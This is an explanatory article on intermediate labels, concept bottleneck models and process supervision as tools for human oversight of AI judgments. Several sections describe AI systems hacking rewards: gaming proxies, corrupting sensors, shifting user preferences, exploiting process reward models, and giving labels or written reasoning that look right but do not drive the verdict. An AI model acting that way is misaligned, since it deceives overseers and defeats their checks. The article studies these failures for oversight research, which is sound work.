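# Intermediate Labels as Checkpoints for Overseeing AI Judgments

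## What is an intermediate label, and what can an overseer do with it?

An intermediate label is a finding that an AI system produces between its input and its final decision, and that a person can mark right or wrong separately from that decision. The final decision, or verdict, can be a classification, an answer or a recommendation. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into a verdict through a very large number of arithmetic operations that people have no names for. An overseer who sees only the verdict can do little except accept or reject it. Intermediate labels give the overseer something smaller to check. Researchers have used them in image recognition, mathematical reasoning and the grading of AI-written text, hoping that a system that has to produce findings is easier to supervise. The worry is that a system trained to produce good findings will learn to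 produce findings that only look good.

Take a model that sorts email into fraudulent and legitimate. A message arrives, and along with the verdict "fraudulent" the model reports three labels: the message asks for payment details (yes), the sender's address does not match the organisation named in the text (yes), and the message puts the reader under time pressure (no). Write $x$ for the email, $c = (c_1, c_2, c_3)$ for the labels, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $y$ for the verdict. The chain is

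$$x \to c \to y$$

and in this case $c = (1, 1, 0)$. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic trivial, that the model calls an email fraudulent whenever at least two labels are 1. Someone who knows that the organisation also sends mail from a second address can now disagree with one particular thing. The labels become $(1, 0, 0)$ and the verdict flips to legitimate.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a working model roughly like this. It detects six features of an email, including "time pressure" and "reply request", and computes the verdict from those six. It classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly. They used only six features to limit how much people would have to read.

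### Concepts, steps and smaller questions

Some labels are concepts, meaning features with a human name, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then computes its verdict from those predictions. Other labels are steps of reasoning. A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and a reader can check each line. For example, the lines might say that an email claims to come from a bank, that the bank's address ends differently from the sender's, and that the addresses therefore do not match. Labels can also be answers to smaller questions, such as "Does this email ask for payment details?" A designer splits the judgment into these questions, puts each one to a model separately, and combines the answers by a rule.

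The same finding could appear in any of these forms, but in practice they differ in who draws up the list and when. Designers usually fix concepts and questions in advance, so every email gets the same three labels and anyone can count how often each one is right. A chain of thought differs for every input, so a person has to decide line by line what would count as a mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the people who marked the model's mathematics could rate each step positive, negative or neutral, and "neutral" covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. Describing a label as "right or wrong on its own" therefore simplifies the practice a little.

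### Reading, correcting and training

The easiest thing an overseer can do with a label is read it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a model's help and wants to know whether the model found the joint space too narrow. Reading the label may change the radiologist's mind, but it does not alter the model.

An overseer can also correct a label. If the radiologist notices that the "bone spur" is an artefact of the image, they can overwrite that label, and the model recomputes its grade. This correction, called an intervention, fixes the grade for this patient but leaves the model unchanged for the next one. Bogani and colleagues distinguished reading from correcting by letting some participants only look at the detected concepts and letting others also change them.

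Training on the labels changes the model, and so changes every later verdict. In supervised training, people supply examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output without an answer to copy, some procedure scores it, and the algorithm shifts the model towards outputs that score well. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. Where no simple check can supply the score, developers use a reward model, a second model they have trained, often on human judgments, to predict how good an output is.

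With intermediate labels available, developers can choose what to score. Outcome supervision scores the verdict alone. Process supervision scores each intermediate step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward for each. In slightly simpler notation, for a solution of $T$ steps, they are

$$R_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a checker accepts } y \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T,$$

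where $r_t$ is the score that step $t$ earns in the light of the input and the steps before it.

In the email filter example, suppose a fraudulent message has true labels $(1, 1, 0)$ and the model reports $(1, 0, 1)$. Two of the reported labels are 1, so the verdict is "fraudulent", which is correct and earns the full outcome reward. Process supervision would credit only the first label and identify the other two as wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. A model was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It gave the correct answer, 12, but its working included the line that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". The model had been trained only on final answers, so nothing in its training had penalised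 a line like that.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human marking of steps as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. Developers therefore often train a process reward model (PRM) to score the steps in a person's place.

All these scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the overseer wants. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing a set of automatic tests stands in for working code. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes $r^{\star}$ for the true objective, $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy, and

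$$\Delta(x, y) = r^{\star}(x, y) - \tilde{r}(x, y)$$

for the gap between them. Training can only push up $\tilde{r}$, since nobody can compute $r^{\star}$. Reward hacking is what happens when the proxy score climbs and the thing it stands for does not, or gets worse. An email filter that earns its reward through a low number of customer complaints could do very well by letting through the frauds that customers never notice.

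### From image attributes to supervised reasoning

The chain from input to labels to verdict predates the worry about oversight, going back at least to 2009 in computer vision. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) presents a method for recognising kinds of animal without any training images of them. It puts a layer of attributes, such as colour and shape, between the image and the verdict, using a table that relates 85 attributes to 50 kinds of animal. Once a system can detect the attributes, it can find a new animal from a written description alone.

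In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 small classifiers for traits such as hair colour and age, and fed their outputs to a final classifier that decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Each trait needed at least 1,000 example images. Online workers labelled the images, and the researchers kept a label only when three workers agreed. They collected over 125,000 labels this way in a month, for less than $5,000.

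Both groups wanted to improve recognition, not to supervise anything. End-to-end networks, which learn to go straight from input to verdict, soon overtook the early attribute models in accuracy, as Koh and colleagues recount. When Koh and colleagues returned to the approach in 2020, much of their argument was about what a person could do with the labels.

### Ought's case for supervising process

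The best-known statement of the argument that intermediate labels make AI safer is a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They write that the post contains almost no new ideas, and credit the new ones mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They place AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In process-based systems, people understand how the task breaks down and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Outcome-based systems are optimised end to end on final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer process-based systems.

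Many important tasks have no outcomes to train on. Nobody can improve a forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years by waiting to see how a few thousand such forecasts turn out. But people do trust some things they have never seen work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them. Ought's example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. For each study, the reviewer asks whether it addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low. The reviewer then discards any study that fails and summarises the rest. Someone can check each of those answers today, without waiting to see the supplements' effects.

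This only works if the long task breaks down into short ones that are meaningful on their own, which Ought calls the fundamental problem. The post shows such a breakdown for literature review, but not for thirty-year forecasts or policy, where the argument would matter most.

The other reason is that systems can game outcome measures, which do not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. More capable systems are optimised harder against the measure, and if corrupting a sensor raises the score more easily than doing the job, training will eventually lead them to corrupt it. Without the outcome measure, training no longer rewards tampering with it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained for total user satisfaction, which could gain by nudging its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own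 merits, a later shift in the users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it.

That last step needs more than scores on steps. $R_{\text{proc}}$ is a sum, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the whole sum, so training can still reward an early step for making later scores easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, showed that ordinary training with step-level rewards can produce this kind of hack. Its remedy is to train each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the step will be later. This removes the incentive for hacks that need several steps, but not for a single step that looks better to the evaluator than it is. It may also reduce performance, because the system will not learn good strategies that the overseer cannot follow. So the argument from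 gaming holds in a narrower form than Ought gave it, because this training shifts the incentive for gaming from the outcome measure to the person or model that scores the steps.

A different objection is that each visible step is itself the outcome of a black-box computation. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* makes this point and calls the term "process-based" almost a shell game. The essay is mostly about another writer's version of the proposal, and it allows that Ought's version may depend on keeping those hidden computations small, which Ought does ask for. The strength of the objection then depends on how much a model can work out between one visible step and the next.

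Developers also face commercial pressure to train systems end to end. Ought concedes that this can almost always improve a system on any one metric, and that it soon destroys the separate meaning of the parts. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's post asked why anyone running a real system would resist doing it. Ought's answer in the post is roughly that the temptation will weaken as process-based systems improve, which is more a hope about engineering than an argument.

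### Four conditions for a useful checkpoint

An intermediate label works as a checkpoint if it is correct, the verdict depends on it, the labels together cover what matters, and it stays correct after developers train on it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Occasional errors in intermediate labels are tolerable when a person is there to fix them, but systematic errors are a bigger problem. Koh and colleagues warn that if a model predicts its concepts badly, there is no reason to expect corrections to have a meaningful effect. The number labeled "bone spur" may track something else, and the rest of the model will have learned to use it as a measure of that instead. Calling a label correct also assumes that people agree on the right answer. Bogani and colleagues chose email for one of their studies partly because readers can reasonably disagree about whether a message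 contains "time pressure".

A label can be accurate and still have no effect on the verdict. Koh and colleagues describe models that predict both the concepts and the verdict directly from the input, $c \leftarrow x \to y$. Overwriting a concept in such a model doesn't change the verdict, so an overseer can't correct the verdict through its labels. For example, an email filter could report three accurate labels but base its verdict on the style of the prose. Chains of thought carry the same risk. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps may not represent the reasoning inside the network.

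Coverage fails when the correct verdict depends on something that no label describes. A fraudulent email whose only trick is an infected attachment triggers none of the three labels in the example. Bogani and colleagues' list includes attachments but has no label for payment details or a mismatched sender. Sometimes the missing item is hard to name. Kumar and colleagues suspected that many cues to a person's identity are hard to describe concisely, so they added classifiers for resemblance to particular reference faces. Compared with the best earlier method, the describable traits alone cut the error rate by about 24%, and the two sets together cut it by about 32%. Training makes such gaps more harmful. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang have proved that an agent optimising a finite set of measures must under-invest in the qualities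 those measures leave out.

The hardest condition to meet is that labels stay accurate under training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes process rewards as denser than outcome rewards but easier to hack when badly specified, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit quirks of that model without reasoning any better. Suppose the reward model for the email filter gives credit for "time pressure" whenever the word "urgent" appears. The filter will learn to look for the word, and its score on that label will rise even as the label becomes less accurate. An accuracy figure from before such training no longer applies, so someone has to measure accuracy again afterwards, using a check that played no part in the training.

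## How does a concept bottleneck model work?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is two models in a row. A concept encoder, $g$, takes the input $x$ and produces one number for each concept on a fixed list. A label predictor, $f$, takes those numbers and produces the verdict. For a photograph of a bird, $g$ might give a high number to "black wings" and a low one to "hooked beak", and $f$ turns the whole list into a species. In the notation of Koh and colleagues,

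$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)),$$

where the hats mark predictions, and $c$ and $y$ without hats are the true values. The list is a bottleneck because $f$ never receives the photograph. Anything it uses has to come through those numbers.

An ordinary image network needs few changes to become a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a training objective that trains each unit to predict its concept. In their models, $g$ was a large network and $f$ was a very small one. In the bird model, $f$ was a weighted sum.

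### A correction in numbers

The email filter can work the same way. Instead of counting labels, let $f$ give each one a weight and convert the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{fraud}) = \sigma(2c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3 - 2.5), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The three labels are again payment details, mismatched address and time pressure. Suppose the encoder misses the mismatched address in a fraudulent message, so that $\hat{c} = (1, 0, 0)$. The total is $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, which gives a fraud probability of 0.38, and the filter lets the message through. If a reader spots the mismatched address and sets $c_2$ to 1, the total becomes $1.5$, the probability rises to 0.82, and the filter classifies the message as fraud.

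In practice, $g$ usually outputs a probability or a raw score instead of a clean 0 or 1. This allows leakage, where the number carries information beyond what the concept says. It also makes it less obvious how to convert a person's "yes" into a number. For their bird models, Koh and colleagues replaced the raw score with a very high or very low value from the range it had taken in training. They also tried a version in which $f$ takes probabilities as input, so that a person can enter a correction directly. Corrections worked better in this version, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

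### Two losses and three ways to train

Each training example needs an input, its true concepts and its true verdict. A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and training lowers it. A CBM has two, summed over the training examples $i$ and the concepts $j$:

$$L_C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \ell_j\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad L_Y = \sum_i \ell\big(f(\cdot),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

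For yes-or-no concepts, the usual choice of $\ell_j$ is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a sender's address does not match, an encoder that gives a mismatch a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The dot in $L_Y$ stands for the input to $f$, which developers can choose during training. Koh and colleagues compared three choices.

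In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts while $g$ separately learns to predict them. This prepares $f$ well for corrected values, but in use $f$ mostly receives $g$'s imperfect predictions, which it was not trained on.

In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions. If $g$ often misses mismatched addresses, $f$ can learn to put less weight on that concept. But because $f$ has adapted to $g$'s mistakes, a correct value that a person enters may be unlike the values $f$ was trained on.

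Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$L_Y + \lambda L_C .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to errors in the concepts. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the named concepts. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result approaches that of sequential training. At values in between, errors in the verdict can also change what the model learns for each concept, which tends to raise accuracy but makes the concepts match their names less closely.

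### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks in 2020. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, each graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis and labelled with 10 concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Knees: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
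|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight. The bottleneck did not hurt performance on knees and may have improved it slightly, but it lowered accuracy on birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird concepts out of an ordinary network after training, they got 9.3% of them wrong, about three times the CBMs' error rate.

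The knee models also needed less data. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues sketch a reason for a simple case in which every relationship is linear. Take $d$ input dimensions and $k$ concepts, and write $\rho$ for the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the verdict. Their result for large training sets then comes to

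$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent CBM}}{\text{excess error of the ordinary model}} \le \frac{k/d + \rho}{1 + \rho},$$

where excess error is the part that more data could remove. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the verdict, the bound is 0.1. So a bottleneck should help most when the concepts are few and people can label them more reliably than they can label the verdict.

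Another test used birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species appeared against the same kind of background throughout training, and the backgrounds were then shuffled among species for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of species wrong, and the joint CBM got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a concept like "black wings", so the model sees it against many backgrounds and is less likely to confuse it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that the CBM's advantage depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing.

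### The corrections came from the dataset

The gain from interventions drew the most attention. Replacing two predicted concepts with true ones cut the typical error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the bird task also rose substantially, but only after several corrections. Independent training performed best once all ten knee concepts were correct, as expected, because its label predictor had learned from true concepts.

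In these experiments, a program made the corrections instead of a person. Koh and colleagues had it look up the true concept in the dataset and write it in, so the results measure what a corrector who never makes mistakes could achieve. They acknowledged this, and said it would take careful human studies to show that a radiologist and a model do better together than apart.

The bird simulation is a more favorable test of corrections than it looks. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the most common values for its species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were. The "true" concepts therefore describe the species and not the bird in the photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of the black tern, which usually has black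 underparts but has white ones in some photographs. For those birds, the correction that leads to the right species is "black", which is false. The researchers also found that correcting every concept reduced the error on birds to zero but left about 29% of verdicts wrong on a dataset of skin conditions. A full set of concepts that is the same for every member of a species nearly identifies the species, so the zero error is weak evidence of how much a birdwatcher's corrections would help.

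Simulated correction has remained common. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still evaluates interventions by swapping in the dataset's own labels.

### Where concept labels come from

Training labels are expensive when experts have to provide them, and annotating ten concepts per example costs roughly ten times as much as annotating one label. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept models published since 2020 and found that 72 of them used the same set of bird photographs.

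Many developers therefore get labels from a vision-language model, a system trained on images together with text. Some ask it whether a concept is present, while others measure how closely the image matches a written description of the concept. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with the reference annotations in three datasets. On birds, the best annotator, Grounding DINO, reached 97% precision (the share of the concepts it reported that were really there) and 90% recall (the share of the concepts really there that it reported). The best annotator managed a little under 70% on both measures for celebrity faces, and barely 30% for computer-generated shapes. These were fairly small models, and Debole and colleagues thought larger ones might do better.

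A model can label concepts poorly and still reach the right verdict. The table gives Debole and colleagues' scores for three bird models that use the same list of concepts. In both columns, 1 is a perfect score.

| Source of the concept labels | Verdict score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Image–text matching (CLIP) | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Direct detection (Grounding DINO) | 0.60 | 0.79 |

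Someone choosing between the two automatic methods by verdict accuracy would pick the one with much worse concepts. This is a serious problem for an overseer who plans to read the concepts, and the only way to detect it is to check a sample of them against human labels.

For text, language models can supply both the list of concepts and the labels. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which used GPT-4 to infer the concepts without human labels. It also notes that concepts from such methods have no standard form and mix topics such as "personal threats" with stylistic features such as "irony or sarcasm". Its own hate speech classifier uses a fixed list of adjectives, and a language model rates how well each one fits the text. A person can quickly check whether an adjective fits, though two people may disagree.

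### Which concept to check first

Nobody will check 112 concepts for every photograph. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, score each concept by how unsure the encoder is about it, how much it could change the verdict, and how much it costs to ask:

$$\text{score}_j = \alpha \cdot \text{uncertainty}_j + \beta \cdot \text{influence}_j - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}_j .$$

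They tune the three weights on held-out data and put the highest-scoring concept to a person, then recompute.

A less uncertain concept can be more worth checking if it has more influence on the prediction. In the earlier email, $\hat{c} = (1, 0, 0)$ and the fraud probability is 0.38. Suppose the encoder assigns a 35% chance to an address mismatch and a 45% chance to time pressure. Time pressure is more uncertain, but confirming it would raise the fraud probability by only 0.24, to 0.62, while confirming the mismatch would raise it by 0.44. The expected changes are $0.45 \times 0.24 \approx 0.11$ for time pressure and $0.35 \times 0.44 \approx 0.15$ for the address, so checking the address is more useful.

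Chauhan and colleagues report accuracy gains of 5–10% over competing methods on birds, knees and chest X-rays, with five questions per case. For one photograph of a bird with closed wings, their method asked about wing shape, which the photograph could not show. A fixed order of questions instead asked about bill shape and wing colour, which were fairly easy to see. For chest X-rays, they counted each concept as 1, 3 or 10 units of effort, depending on how hard it is to label. They ran no tests with people and again took the answers from the dataset.

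Choosing which concepts to correct first can save many corrections. On birds, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain ones. On skin images, ranking concepts by the expected change in the verdict worked best, though its advantage over random choice was smaller than on birds. Computing the expected change means rerunning $f$ about twice per concept, which takes little time compared with an expert's work. Weights alone are a poor guide because a heavily weighted concept may already be right. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that ranking concepts by weight took more corrections to fix a wrong verdict than ranking them by the potential gain from correcting them.

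A related approach reduces how much there is to check. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, have the model consult its own concept predictions one at a time and stop once the diagnosis is clear. Their method starts by linking every pair of known cases that have different diagnoses. Each finding rules out the cases that disagree with it and cuts their links, and the method picks the finding that it expects to cut the most. Where the encoder is too unsure about a concept it may abstain. The method measures the remaining doubt by

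$$G = 1 - \sum_y p_y^2,$$

the chance that two diagnoses drawn at random from the current probabilities would differ. For the email this is 0.47 before the correction and 0.30 after it.

On five sets of medical images, 27.1% of the strongest earlier method's correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept. ReCAP reduced this to 9.6% and used fewer than half as many concepts. Checking only the diagnoses would catch none of the remaining errors, because those diagnoses are correct.

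### Language models and captions

A CBM for text classification needs few changes, and Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software already works this way without being called a CBM. In these systems, which they call typed decision models, a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a rule turns the answers into an action. Putting concepts inside a language model is harder. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds a layer to an existing model that re-expresses its internal state in terms of named concepts, so that people can read or edit them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers, but they are learned during training. This means no list of concepts is needed, but somebody has to work out what each one means before marking it right or wrong.

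A language model has to predict almost anything, and no list of concepts covers that. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off: a strict bottleneck may throw away information that the task needs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, deal with this by relaxing the bottleneck. Their model, Steerling-8B, splits its internal state just before the output into three parts, so that the score of each possible next word $v$ is a sum:

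$$\text{score}(v) = \underbrace{W_v \cdot \hat{k}}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{W_v \cdot \hat{u}}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \underbrace{W_v \cdot \varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}} .$$

The known part draws on a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, which an automatic pipeline used to label over a trillion words and word fragments of training text. The unknown part holds features the model learned on its own, and the remainder is whatever neither part captures. A developer can see how much each named concept contributed to a word, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

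Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models trained across a thousandfold range of computation, the penalty for adding readable concepts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence against the old assumption that it grows with model size. But an overseer can mark only the known part right or wrong, and the other two parts can still influence every word.

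*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) drops the list of concepts. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, a program deletes any class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. This method identified 76.9% of birds correctly, compared with 59–70% for concept models built on convolutional image networks and 84–87% for two built on vision transformers, a stronger kind of image network. On flowers, it did worse than every concept model with a reported score.

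A person can correct a caption by editing it. To simulate this, Cagliyan and colleagues took the classes the model most often got wrong and added to each caption the phrase most typical of the true class. Accuracy on birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. But choosing the phrase requires knowing the true class, and the phrase may not be true of that particular photograph. The test therefore shows that the classifier responds to edits, but not that edits that accurately describe the photograph would help.

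### Reward models

The design also fits reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. An ordinary one returns a single number with no reason attached. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, compute the reward for an answer $a$ to a prompt $q$ as

$$r(q, a) = w_1(q)\,c_1(q, a) + \dots + w_{10}(q)\,c_{10}(q, a).$$

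The ten concepts include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(q,a) - r(q,b))$.

GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging, for example, which of two answers was more coherent. To avoid paying for every label, Laguna and colleagues had the bottleneck model select the ones it was likely to learn most from. Its concepts became accurate faster than when labels were chosen at random, but, as with the bird models, this did not improve the final predictions. Its accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same.

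By contrast, *IR³* (2026) starts from a trained language model, reconstructs the reward that seems to have shaped it, and splits that reward into separate features. This method doesn't need concept labels, but people can inspect the features only after training.

The idea of a correction is harder to apply to open-ended writing. *CraftAlign* (2026), which uses a layer of writing features to guide the revision of AI-written stories, notes that a story has no single true set of features to restore. Its method tries several changes and keeps those that move the story towards a target style.

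### When concepts help

With real data, it is hard to tell whether a CBM failed because of its design or its labels, so Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they knew the true rule. In one, the model sorts pictures of robots into two made-up types by their body parts. An ordinary network got 88% right. A CBM that had exactly the concepts in the rule got 84.5%, which rose to 92% after a program corrected all its concepts.

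They then gave the CBM only the concepts that people would plausibly have listed after seeing a limited sample, which lacked some kinds of foot. With this list, the CBM stayed about 2 points behind the ordinary network even when every concept was correct. It was right about 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others, because correcting concepts cannot add one that is missing from the list. Three designs that pass extra image information to the label predictor did not beat the ordinary network either. When a vision-language model had labelled the concepts, correcting them to their true values usually made the label predictions worse because of leakage.

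Who makes the corrections also matters, even when average accuracy is the same. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections recovered 42% of the possible gain, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly across concepts, while the language model was guessing on whether the robot had knees, the concept that the encoder most often got wrong.

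Concepts helped much more in a task with a strict rule. Models had to decide whether a completed Sudoku board was valid, and the CBM had one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. Each model could hand difficult boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The CBM handled 80% of boards by itself and the ordinary network handled 3%, probably because the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule at once. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a similar result in other tasks where many conditions must all hold, such as checking that a form is complete.

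A longer list of concepts is more likely to contain an error. If each of $m$ concepts is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is $1 - (1 - \epsilon)^m$. With 27 concepts, 24% of boards would have at least one error at an error rate of 1%, and 56% would at a rate of 3%. When Skirzyński and colleagues blurred the images, the accuracy of each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards that the CBM could handle alone fell from 80% to 59%. Having a person check up to three concepts on each remaining board raised the share handled to 71%.

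## Does the verdict depend only on the concepts shown?

Koh and colleagues designed the concept bottleneck model so that its verdict relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". This is true in a narrow sense, because the label predictor receives only the concept scores. But an overseer reads each score as "present" or "absent", and the score can contain information that those words leave out.

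Suppose an email filter scores "time pressure" at 0.91 for fraudulent messages and 0.89 for legitimate ones, in a batch where every message urges the reader to act quickly. Any score above 0.5 counts as present, so every label is correct. A label predictor that outputs "fraudulent" for scores above 0.90 also gets every verdict right, even though time pressure is present in all the messages. Through training, the small difference in scores has come to encode something else that separates the two groups, perhaps the style of the prose.

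Now suppose a reader looks at a genuine reminder about a tax deadline, confirms that it puts people under time pressure, and sets the score to 1. The label was correct both before and after this change, but the verdict flips to "fraudulent". This is leakage, and it makes both reading and correcting the labels unreliable.

### Measuring the extra information

Information theory gives leakage an exact definition. The entropy of the verdict, $H(Y)$, measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing anything. It is 1 bit if half the emails are fraudulent. The mutual information $I(A; Y)$ is the amount of that uncertainty that goes away once they know $A$. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two ways in which a predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ can hold more than the true concept $C_i$:

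$$\underbrace{I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)}_{\text{task leakage}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)}_{\text{leakage between concepts}}$$

In the batch above, the score shows task leakage because it provides the full 1 bit about the verdict, while the true label provides 0 bits because it is the same for every email. If the second decimal instead recorded whether the sender's address matched, the score would leak information about another concept.

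*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) scores task leakage from 0 to 1. It subtracts the information the true concept gives about the verdict from the information the predicted concept gives, then divides the difference by $H(Y)$. A negative difference counts as zero. The email filter scores 1, the worst possible value.

Accuracy figures can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated shapes, and both got essentially every concept and verdict right. They differed only in $\lambda$, the weight joint training gives to concept errors, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the second fell 67 percentage points short.

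### The first signs of trouble

Doubts about the bottleneck appeared within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same knee X-rays, each with only one concept. They compared each model with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for that concept. If the bottleneck worked, the model should do no better than this predictor.

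For each of the ten concepts, the jointly trained models predicted the arthritis grade more accurately than the predictor given the concept's true value. Their typical errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, against 0.59 to 0.80 for that predictor. With the tenth concept alone, the joint model's error was 0.44, nearly as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. The independently trained model's error with that concept was 0.79, about what would be expected from the information in the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended.

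They also mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept. The "wing pattern" concept responded to the whole bird, and "leg color" did not respond to the leg. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledged, the mapping methods may not suit these models.

Joint training encourages leakage because errors in the verdict shape the concept scores. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can also occur without that incentive. They trained an encoder to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using data that contained no 4s or 5s, so both true labels were always "no". A second network then used only the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Its predictions were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

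An image's score for "is a 4" depends on how far it lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so 9s and 0s get different scores even though neither is a 4. The label predictor can use those differences even if nobody trained the encoder to supply them.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues had a model judge whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but gave it concepts for only two of them. The chance that it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case was 0.875 with the two true concepts and 0.999 with jointly trained concept scores. The model had encoded the missing concept in the scores for the other two.

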